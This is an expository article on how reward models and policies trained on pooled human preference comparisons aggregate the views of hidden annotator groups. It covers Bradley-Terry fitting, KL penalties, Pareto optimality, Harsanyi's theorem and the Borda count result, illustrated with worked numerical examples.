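# Pareto optimality of policies trained on preferences from hidden groups of annotators

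## Preference data, hidden groups of annotators and Pareto optimality

Pareto optimality is a standard from economics for choices that affect several parties. A choice is Pareto optimal if no other available choice would make one party better off without making another worse off. Here the choice is a policy, the rule a trained AI system uses to pick its outputs, possibly at random, and the parties are groups of people with different preferences. Developers train many systems on judgements from such groups, but the training records often don't show who made which judgement, so it is hard to tell whether the resulting policy is Pareto optimal for them.

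### From comparisons to a policy

Preference data usually consists of comparisons, each recording which of two outputs an annotator preferred. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it. Annotators only need to recognise it to make a comparison. Developers still collect such data. Anthropic's 2026 system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

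The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its stages. Developers fine-tune a language model on good examples, sample pairs of answers from it, and ask annotators to choose the one they prefer in each pair. They fit a reward model to these choices, and it gives every output a score. They then train the policy to produce outputs with high scores.

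The Bradley-Terry model usually supplies the link between scores and choices. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers a is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the lead, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability as scores of 2 and 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that comparisons can identify only differences in reward.

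Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose annotators compared a with b 100 times and preferred a in 75 of them. The best-fitting lead is the one for which the formula gives 0.75, which is ln 3, or about 1.10. In practice developers minimise a loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each recorded choice. In this example the loss is 0.69 at a lead of 0, 0.56 at 1.10 and 0.63 at 2. It is higher at 2 than at 1.10 because the model gives the 25 choices of b a much lower probability.

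When developers train the policy, they maximise its expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, since the reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was fitted to. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy under this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r(y)/β). If the starting model gave a and b equal probability, β is 1, and a scores ln 3 higher than b, the policy answers a 75% of the time. Halving β raises the share to 90%. A moderate majority among annotators can therefore produce a policy that gives the majority's answer almost every time, and Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in the reward model grow in the same way.

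Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. It rearranges that last formula to express one answer's lead over another as β times the difference between the logarithms of their probability ratios. Each ratio is the answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Developers can then replace the lead in the Bradley-Terry formula with this expression and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

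### Hidden context

Both routes assume that a single scoring of outputs holds for everybody. Liu and colleagues describe the model as assuming that all annotators share one preference mechanism and disagree only by chance.

The 75 choices out of 100 in the earlier example could come from annotators who all lean towards a and pick it three times in four. They could also come from a group in which three quarters always pick a and the rest always pick b. The record, the fitted scores and the policy are the same in both cases. But in the second case, the fit has settled a conflict between people against the quarter who wanted b. Halpern and colleagues say that reward modelling then stops being pure statistical estimation and becomes a form of preference aggregation.

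Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, named the general problem "hidden context", meaning any information that affects a comparison but does not reach the model that learns from it. In their notation, the value of an output a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and how often a beats b in the data is an average over all values of z. In the second case above, z is the kind of annotator, and the average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.

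The most obvious source of hidden groups is that people want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an admissions chatbot for high school students that learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but much worse for the students who need the grant. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that hands people objects, where the better side for the handover depends on which hand a person uses.

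For their theory, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues define a hidden group as annotators who rank everything in the dataset identically. Traits such as income or handedness matter only insofar as they affect the rankings, so two people with the same nationality, age and income may belong to different groups. Some datasets record annotators' demographics. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for example, presents one with over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, with subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Such records help, but they are only a proxy for shared rankings.

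It is hard to establish how much of this kind of disagreement exists. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if one means the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark answers as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants judged each answer. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. This is good evidence that keeping only one winner discards acceptable answers, but it is weak evidence that the participants fall into groups. They marked answers as acceptable in 625 of 963 judgments, about 65%, and if every judgment were an independent draw with that probability, a majority would still accept two or more answers on about 80% of prompts.

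A second source is differing interpretations of the labelling criterion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If each applies their own reading consistently, repeating the questions would not expose the difference. Missing information has a similar effect. If annotators' preferences shift with the day of the week or the month and the dataset omits the date, the training data will contain unexplained contradictions.

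Annotators also make mistakes when they get tired, guess, or answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that these mistakes leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from a dataset, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. This makes hidden groups harder to identify, because a split in the labels could come from two groups with firm views or from one group answering carelessly.

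### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

The best-studied real case involves two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected a set of comparisons for each at Anthropic. For the first set, crowd workers asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response. The core data has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The workers mostly used their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful", and in a later check the researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

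Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Bai and colleagues report that reward models trained mainly on one criterion did much worse than chance on the other, so on many pairs the more helpful response must also be the more harmful one. If a developer merges the two datasets without recording which criterion each comparison used, the criterion becomes hidden context, exactly as if two groups of people had labelled the data.

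Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to each half and to the mixture. They then compared the scores each model gave to a safe response and a harmful one for each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. They also checked how often each model agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Comparisons used | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
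|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unmarked | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on the mixture keeps most of the agreement on helpfulness, but it scores the harmful response higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. Siththaranjan and colleagues also fitted a variant that gives each output a range of scores instead of a single one, and computed the share of the variation in scores that the outputs account for. That share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the mixture, so the effect of hidden context is measurable here.

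This is a fairly easy case, though. The experimenters knew which half each comparison came from and could check their reading of the trace. The criterion is probably also only partly hidden, since the text of a request often shows whether harm is at issue. That may be why Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models did better on both halves. By contrast, when two annotators have opposed values, the prompt may not indicate which of them labelled it.

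### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

A small example from Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, is enough to define the central terms exactly. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which are worth 1, 1/2 and 0 to half of the population (the A-first group) and 0, 1/2 and 1 to the other half (the C-first group). We add a fourth answer, D, worth 0.3 to both groups.

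The group value of a policy is the average reward it gives a group, by that group's own reward function.

| Policy | Value to the A-first group | Value to the C-first group |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always C | 0 | 1 |
| A or C, by a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always D | 0.3 | 0.3 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If the measures are the group values, always answering B dominates always answering D, because B gives both groups 0.5 and D gives both 0.3. Always answering A does not dominate always answering D, because the C-first group would get 0 instead of 0.3. A policy is Pareto optimal in group values if no other policy dominates it. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such policies, or of the group values they give.

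The Pareto-optimal policies in this example are exactly those that never answer D. Let a policy give A, B, C and D with probabilities p, q, s and d. Its value is p + q/2 + 0.3d to the A-first group and s + q/2 + 0.3d to the C-first group. These values sum to p + q + s + 0.6d, which equals 1 − 0.4d. A policy that never answers D therefore has the highest possible sum, 1, and no policy dominates it, because a dominating policy would need a higher sum. A policy that sometimes answers D is dominated by the same policy with B in place of D, which gives each group 0.2d more. The frontier is therefore the straight line of group values from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Always answering A is on the frontier even though it gives the C-first group nothing, because dominance does not weigh one group's gain against another's loss.

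A policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy is strictly better for every group. If a fifth answer were worth 1 to the A-first group and 0.2 to the C-first group, it would dominate A. But A would still be weakly Pareto optimal, because no policy can give the A-first group more than 1.

The same definition of dominance works with other measures. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues treat each comparison in the data as a test, which a policy passes if it gives the preferred output the higher probability. A policy is Pareto optimal on the labels if no other policy dominates it on these tests. They prove that, for noiseless data, the best policy for any one hidden group is Pareto optimal in this sense. Developers have these comparisons, whereas calculating group values requires reward functions that nobody has written down.

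Removing the group labels from the example shows the difference between the two. The population splits evenly between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C, so, as Zhong and colleagues note, the pooled comparisons don't distinguish the three answers. They do show that everyone prefers B to D, and a pooled reward model, which in effect ranks outputs by a voting rule called Borda count, puts D last. But a policy trained with the penalty described earlier keeps some probability on every answer its starting model could give, so if D is one of those answers, the trained policy falls slightly short of the frontier.

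Now suppose B were worth 0.4 to both groups instead of 0.5. Each group would still rank the four answers as before, so annotators who always choose the answer worth more to them would produce the same comparisons, with or without group labels. But always answering B, which was Pareto optimal before, would now be dominated by flipping a coin between A and C, which gives both groups 0.5 on average. Hidden groups therefore raise the questions of whether a policy trained on people's comparisons is Pareto optimal and whether anyone can tell from the comparisons that it is.

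## Group-optimal and population-optimal policies measured by group values

Suppose first that a developer knows every group's reward function and only has to choose a policy. A group-optimal policy maximises one group's value, and a population-optimal policy maximises the average of the group values, weighted by group size. The population-optimal policy is Pareto optimal in group values if every group has some weight in the average. A group-optimal policy may not be, because its group may be indifferent between outputs when the choice matters a great deal to other groups.

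### Group values and random policies

With M groups, a policy π has a vector of group values, V(π) = (V₁(π), …, V_M(π)). Zhong and colleagues average each entry over random prompts and the policy's random answers, using the same prompts for every group.

If policies may be random, the set of attainable vectors is convex, which means that every point on the line segment between two attainable vectors is also attainable. Given two policies π and π′, a third can follow π with probability p and π′ the rest of the time. Each group's expected reward from the third policy is p times its reward from π plus 1 − p times its reward from π′, so the new vector is pV(π) + (1 − p)V(π′). Varying p from 0 to 1 covers the whole segment. For long interactions, Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, assumes that the system makes this random choice once, before it receives any input, and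 then keeps to it.

With finitely many prompts and answers, the set is also a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, as Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*. Its corners are the values of deterministic policies, which always give the same answer to the same prompt. Reaching an optimum therefore takes little randomness. For two groups, a theorem in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) implies that a mixture of at most two deterministic policies is enough.

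In the earlier example, a fair coin toss between A and C gives each group a value of 0.5. Whether this is better than always answering B depends on how good a compromise B is.

| Worth of B to both groups | Always B | Coin toss between A and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) | The coin toss dominates B |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Tie |
| 0.6 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | B dominates the coin toss |

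When B is worth 0.6, the frontier becomes two line segments, one from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.6) and one from (0.6, 0.6) to (0, 1).

If policies had to be deterministic, B would be Pareto optimal even at 0.4, because neither A nor C alone dominates it. Zhong and colleagues state their guarantees for reward-based learning relative to the best deterministic policy, so a policy that is efficient in their sense could still be dominated by a random one. This probably matters less for a chatbot, because a deterministic policy that answers A to half of a large number of similar prompts and C to the other half has nearly the same group values as a coin toss between A and C.

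### Maximising a weighted sum

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear weighted sums as by far the most popular way to combine several objectives into one. Here, the sum gives each group i a weight wᵢ and scores a policy π by w₁V₁(π) + … + w_M V_M(π). If all the weights are positive, any policy that maximises this sum is Pareto optimal in group values.

Suppose π maximises the weighted sum but some π′ dominates it. Then Vᵢ(π′) − Vᵢ(π) is at least zero for every group and above zero for at least one. Because every weight is positive, the weighted sum of these differences is above zero. So π′ has a higher weighted sum than π, which contradicts the assumption. The argument also works for deterministic policies, and for any objective that rises whenever one group's value rises and no other group's value falls.

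If some weights are zero, the proof fails, because π′ might be better only for a group with zero weight. The policy that maximizes the weighted sum is still weakly Pareto optimal. At least one weight is positive, so a policy that was strictly better for every group would have a higher sum.

Conversely, every weakly Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights, not all zero. This requires random policies, which make the set of attainable vectors convex. If π is weakly Pareto optimal, no attainable vector is strictly better than V(π) for every group. The vectors that would be strictly better for every group also form a convex set, so a flat surface (a line, if there are two groups) separates them from the attainable vectors. The direction perpendicular to this surface gives the weights. No weight can be negative, because any group's value can increase without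 limit within the set of better vectors. Critch proves this for two parties, using "Pareto optimal" for what is here called weakly Pareto optimal.

Qiu and colleagues give a sharper version of this result. Because the attainable set is a polytope, every policy that is Pareto optimal in the full sense maximises a weighted sum of the groups' values with all weights positive. This depends on the polytope's flat sides. If the attainable set were a quarter disc of radius 1, the point (1, 0) would be Pareto optimal, but any positive weight on the second group would move the maximum elsewhere on the arc.

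In the example, let w be the weight of the A-first group and 1 − w the weight of the C-first group. Always answering A scores w, always answering C scores 1 − w, and always answering B scores whatever B is worth. If B is worth 0.6, it wins for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. If B is worth 0.4, it never wins, because the larger of w and 1 − w is at least 0.5. If B is worth 0.5, it can win only when w is exactly 0.5, and then every policy that mixes A, B and C ties with it. With any other weight, the best policy is always answering A or always answering C. Maximising a weighted sum can therefore reach every point on a straight stretch of the frontier but can't select a particular one. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues prefer an objective that minimises the largest weighted shortfall from each group's best achievable value.

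### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The weighted sum has an older defence in welfare economics, John Harsanyi's social-aggregation theorem of 1955. The theorem concerns how society as a whole should rank prospects, which are lotteries over outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain its two assumptions in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The first is that society and each individual rank prospects by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. The second is the Pareto condition that a prospect at least as good for everyone is at least as good for society, and strictly better for society if it is also better for someone. It follows that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

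Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive this using two people, Ann and Bob, who are dividing fruit. Let W(x, y) be the social value of an outcome worth x to Ann and y to Bob, with W(0, 0) = 0. One prospect gives an even chance of (x, y) or (0, 0), and another gives an even chance of (x, 0) or (0, y). In both, Ann has an even chance of x or 0 and Bob has an even chance of y or 0, so the prospects are equally good by the Pareto condition. Therefore ½W(x, y) = ½W(x, 0) + ½W(0, y), and W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y). The same reasoning, applied to lotteries that affect only Ann, gives W(x, 0) as x times a constant, which is Ann's weight.

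In 1955 Harsanyi used a weaker condition, that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is. This still produces a weighted sum, but the weights can be negative. For example, a society that ranked prospects by minus the sum of everyone's utility would satisfy the condition. *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* gives conditions that rule this out. The weights are non-negative if society ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever everyone does, and positive if society also strictly prefers the first prospect whenever, in addition, somebody strictly prefers it. The same two kinds of weights distinguish weak from full Pareto optimality in the result about policies.

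Harsanyi's original proof of the theorem contains a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but several later writers proved the result in other ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) relaxes the Pareto condition to let society choose an option that is slightly worse than another for everyone, and finds that the social ranking must still be close to a weighted sum.

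But the theorem is about a complete ranking of prospects, and a developer needs only one policy. The developer can reach a Pareto-optimal policy without adding up utilities, for instance by maximising the product of the group values when they are all positive. By the converse above, that policy also maximises some weighted sum, but the developer would discover the weights afterwards instead of choosing them.

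Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and Critch considers the case where they don't. A robot will give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob or split it, and each of them values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensor will show the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show green. Giving the cake to Alice on red and to Bob on green is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to each of them by their own beliefs, while splitting it is worth 20. A robot that waits for the colour and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities can't achieve this, because the colour doesn't change either person's utilities. Critch instead multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the observed colour. If the weights start equal and the sensor shows red, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores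 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20.

Annotators can disagree about facts as well as values, for example about whether a piece of medical advice would work. The group values used here treat each group's reward for an answer as given, whether the groups disagree about facts or about values.

### The population-optimal policy

The population-optimal policy maximises the sum of the groups' values, weighted by each group's share of the population. The policy is Pareto optimal if every group has a positive share, even one as small as 1%, but a small group may still get nothing. Suppose B is worth 0.5 to everyone and 51% of the population is in the A-first group. Always answering A scores 0.51 and always answering B scores 0.5, so the population-optimal policy always answers A, and the other 49% get nothing.

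Training only gets close to an optimum, and a policy that is nearly optimal on average can still leave a small group much worse off than necessary. Suppose the policy's weighted average is within ε of the best possible, and some other policy could raise group i's value by δ without harming anyone else. That change would raise the average by at least wᵢδ, so δ can be at most ε/wᵢ. With ε = 0.01, a group that makes up half the population could gain at most 0.02 this way. For a group that makes up 2%, the limit is 0.5, which is half of the whole scale in the example.

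A group absent from the data has no weight in the average and gets no guarantee. If everyone who gave feedback to the admissions chatbot came from a high-income family and did not mind whether it mentioned the Pell Grant, a chatbot that never mentioned the grant could be population-optimal for them. Once students who need the grant count as a group, a chatbot that tells them about it dominates the first one. If the high-income students even slightly preferred not to hear about the grant, the first chatbot might be Pareto optimal after all, but the average would still not limit how much the missing group could lose.

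All of this assumes that the developer can maximise the average reward. The population-optimal policy is harder to find when the comparisons have no group labels, because a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons may not rank outputs by their average reward.

### Ties and group-optimal policies

A group-optimal policy gives one group all the weight, so in general it is only weakly Pareto optimal. Suppose answers X and Y are both worth 1 to the first group, while X is worth 0 and Y is worth 1 to the second. Always answering X is optimal for the first group and has group values (1, 0). Always answering Y has group values (1, 1), so it dominates always answering X. Qiu and colleagues give a similar example with five options, two of which tie for the highest value, 0.8, on the first reward function but are worth 0.2 and 0.7 on the second.

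A group-optimal policy can fail to be Pareto optimal only if the group has more than one optimal policy, because any policy that dominates it must be at least as good for that group and therefore also optimal for it. If the group has several optimal policies, the developer can get a Pareto-optimal one by choosing the policy with the highest average value for the other groups. Any policy that dominated this one would also be optimal for the first group and have a higher average for the others, which contradicts the choice.

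Exact ties are likely to be common in a system that handles many kinds of prompts. For example, people who never ask about financial aid may not care how a chatbot answers questions about it. A policy could then be optimal for them even if its answers to those questions are useless to the people who do ask.

### The effect of a KL penalty

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, there is only one optimal policy for a single group's reward or for any weighted average of the groups' rewards. Suppose two different policies both maximised the penalised objective. An even mixture of them would have the average of their expected rewards but a KL divergence lower than the average of theirs, because KL divergence is strictly convex. The mixture would therefore score higher than either policy, which contradicts the assumption that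 both were optimal.

If the penalty counts against every group, group i's penalised value is Vᵢ(π) minus β times the KL divergence. Each group then has a single optimal policy, which is Pareto optimal in penalised values by the argument about ties. The converse of the weighted-sum theorem also holds for penalised values, because a mixture of two policies gives each group at least the corresponding average of its penalised values. The Pareto-optimal policies under the penalty are therefore exactly those that maximise the penalised value for some weighted average of the groups' rewards, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

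The group-optimal policy can still fail to be Pareto optimal in reward alone. In the earlier example, if the starting model gives X and Y a probability of one half each, the first group's penalised optimum is the starting model itself, because that group scores X and Y equally. The starting model has group values of (1, 0.5) and no penalty. Always answering Y gives (1, 1), which dominates if only reward counts, but its KL divergence from the starting model is ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, its penalised values are (0.31, 0.31), which no longer dominate the starting model's (1, 0.5).

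Reducing β does not help the group-optimal policy here, since X and Y remain tied and the policy stays at (1, 0.5) however small the penalty is. It does help the population-optimal policy. If the groups are of equal size, X has an average reward of 0.5 and Y has 1, so the penalised optimum answers Y 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% of the time with β = 0.1. The policy never quite reaches the frontier, but a small enough β brings it as close as the developer likes. In general, its weighted average falls short of the best possible by at most β times the KL divergence of the best unpenalised policy, because if the shortfall were larger, that policy would score higher on the penalised objective.

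The KL penalty also selects a single policy when the frontier is straight and many policies are optimal for the same weights. Critch suggested changing the parties' utilities very slightly to make the frontier curved, and the penalty has much the same effect. But the policy it selects depends on the starting model. If B is worth 0.5 to both groups and the groups are of equal size, then A, B and C all have an average reward of 0.5, and training leaves the starting model unchanged. If that model answers A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, the A-first group gets 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and the C-first group gets 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, even though both groups have the same weight.

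### Units of reward

Dominance compares each group's value under one policy with the same group's value under another. Multiplying all of one group's rewards by 3 or adding a constant to them doesn't change the result of any comparison, so the same policies remain Pareto optimal.

Multiplying one group's rewards by a constant changes the weighted average and can change which policy is population-optimal. Suppose the groups are of equal size and B is worth 0.6 to both. Always answering B is population-optimal, with an average of 0.6 against 0.5 for A or C. Now multiply the A-first group's rewards by 3. A is worth 3 to that group and averages 1.5, B averages (1.8 + 0.6)/2 = 1.2, and C still averages 0.5. The population-optimal policy switches from B to A, just as it would if the A-first group had three times as many members. Conversely, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that because the unit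 of a utility scale is arbitrary, the weights can be built into the scales and Harsanyi's sum written without weights.

In preference learning, the Bradley-Terry formula sets the scale of rewards by how consistently people choose. Suppose the developer fits a separate reward model to each of two groups of equal size. The first group picks a over b 95% of the time, so its reward for a is higher by ln 19, or 2.94. The second picks b over a 75% of the time, so its reward for b is higher by ln 3, or 1.10. The average reward favours a by (2.94 − 1.10)/2 = 0.92. This may be what the developer wants if the first group cares more, but if the second group was less consistent only because its members were tired, the average gives the first group more weight for being attentive.

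### Merging and splitting groups

Since the groups are hidden, a developer may divide the annotators incorrectly. Suppose the developer merges several groups and gives the merged group the average of their values, weighted by size. Every policy that is Pareto optimal for the resulting groups is also Pareto optimal for the original ones. To prove this, suppose that π′ dominates π for the original groups. Switching from π to π′ then lowers no original group's value and raises at least one. The switch therefore also lowers no resulting group's value and raises at least one, so π is not Pareto optimal for the resulting groups either.

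Merging groups can thus only remove policies from the frontier, and splitting them can only add policies. When B is worth 0.6 and two equal groups are merged, always answering B becomes the only Pareto-optimal policy, because it averages 0.6 and every other policy averages less. Now suppose there are three answers and three groups, and each group values a different answer at 1 and the others at 0. The group values of any policy then sum to 1, so no policy dominates another and all of them are Pareto optimal.

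The same proof covers groupings that cut across the hidden ones, such as countries. It requires that members of a hidden group have the same rewards wherever they live, and that every hidden group has members in at least one of the countries. Each country's value is then a weighted average of hidden-group values, and a policy that is Pareto optimal for the countries is Pareto optimal for the hidden groups.

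A policy can be Pareto optimal for the hidden groups without being Pareto optimal for the countries. Suppose 55% of one country and 45% of another belong to the A-first group, and everyone else belongs to the C-first group. Each group values its first choice at 1, B at 0.6 and its last choice at 0. Always answering A is then worth 0.55 to the first country and 0.45 to the second, and always answering C is worth 0.45 and 0.55. Always answering B is worth 0.6 to both countries, so it dominates A and C at the country level, even though every member of the A-first group would lose 0.4 in a switch from A to B. A comparison by country can therefore confirm that a policy is Pareto optimal for the hidden groups, but it can't show that a policy isn't.

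## What one reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Any policy that maximises a positively weighted sum of the group values is Pareto optimal, but a developer who doesn't know which group each comparison came from can't compute that sum. Developers usually maximise the score of a single reward model trained on the pooled comparisons instead. If the model can give each answer whatever score fits the data best, it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. No other answer is preferred by everyone to the top-ranked one, but a random mixture of answers can still be better for every group. Simpler reward models can also score an answer above one that every annotator prefers to it.

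### The Borda theorem

The Borda count of an answer is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random answer from the same set. For a set of n answers,

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_c p(a, c),

where p(a, c) is the share of annotators who prefer a to c. A tie counts as one half, and the sum includes the comparison of a with itself, which is also a tie. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled reward model scores a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. They assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a model that can give any answer any score.

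The proof is short. At the best-fitting scores, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation for every answer a:

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a lead of x. The right side is n times the Borda count of a. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. A penalty on large scores adds another increasing term to the left side and leaves the order unchanged. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

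The following example (own example) has four answers and two groups of equal size, which always choose the answer worth more to them.

| Answer | Worth to the A-first group | Worth to the C-first group | Average | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.375 | −0.53 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

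Half of the annotators prefer B to A, half prefer B to C, and everyone prefers B to D. If we count B as tied with itself, its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625. This is the highest of the four, although B's average reward is lower than that of A or C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on a small artificial problem in which the answers are numbers between 0 and 1. All annotators value an answer below 0.8 at its own number, but for answers of 0.8 or more, half of them value it at twice its number and the rest at zero. An answer's average reward therefore equals its number, and the best answer on average is 1. The Borda count rises to 0.9 for answers just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8 and reaches only 0.55 at 1. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average reward.

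The theorem also applies to direct preference optimisation, which minimises the same loss. If the policy can take any form, the answers with the highest Borda counts gain the most probability relative to the starting model.

The ranking depends on which answers the developer compares. Without D in the table, A, B and C would all have a Borda count of 0.5, so the winner depends on the presence of D, an answer that nobody would choose. Adding a near copy of an answer can also change the winner. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer X to Y, and the developer adds Y′, a slightly worse wording of Y. The majority ranks X, Y, Y′ and the minority ranks Y, Y′, X. X has a Borda count of (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57, but Y has (0.5 + 0.4 + 1)/3 = 0.63 and moves into first place.

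This matters for language models because developers sample the answers from a model that often gives the same answer in different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each sampled answer by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other sampled answer. Answers in crowded regions then count for less. The developer still has to choose how to measure the distance between answers, and the ranking depends on that choice.

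### Borda count and average reward

In the notation introduced earlier, u(a, z) is the reward of answer a to someone with hidden context z. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that

BC(a) = E_z[F_z(u(a, z))],

where F_z(x) is the share of answers worth less than x to that person, counting ties as half. The average reward is E_z[u(a, z)]. Borda count thus replaces each person's reward for an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's own ranking. B is at the 62.5th percentile for both groups whether it is worth 0.21 or 0.99 to them.

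If each person's rewards roughly follow a bell curve, the Borda count gives very high and very low rewards less weight than the average does. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences, but also neglects a small group with a great need.

Pooling comparisons can disadvantage students who need the Pell Grant. Suppose 80% of an admissions chatbot's users come from high-income families and lose 1 unit of reward when it mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 (illustrative numbers). Mentioning the grant gives an average reward of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, and leaving it out gives 0. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so that answer has a Borda count of 0.65 against 0.35, and the pooled reward model favours it.

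Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average reward rank answers the same way if people's deviations from each answer's average reward are independent and identically distributed across answers, and if the difference between two deviations is centred on zero and can be arbitrarily small. Random errors of judgement may well meet these conditions, but differences between hidden groups usually don't. In the four-answer example, anyone who gets 0.5 more than average from A gets 0.5 less than average from C, so the deviations aren't independent. Nobody deviates from the average on B, so they aren't identically distributed either.

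The Borda count can rank answers differently from their average value even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair. In another example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer P is worth 10 to 60% of annotators and nothing to the rest. Answer Q is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the remaining 10%, all of whom get nothing from P. Answer R is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. P beats both Q and R with 60% of annotators, and Q beats R with 90%, so the majority always agrees with the averages. But the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, which puts Q first because its larger margin over R outweighs its loss to P.

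No method can always recover the annotators' average values from their comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two answers, X and Y. X is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, Y is worth 3 to half of the annotators and −1 to the other half. In another, Y is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. Y is better than X on average in the first population and worse in the second, but both populations split evenly between X and Y. Any ranking a method produces from those comparisons will therefore be wrong for one of the populations.

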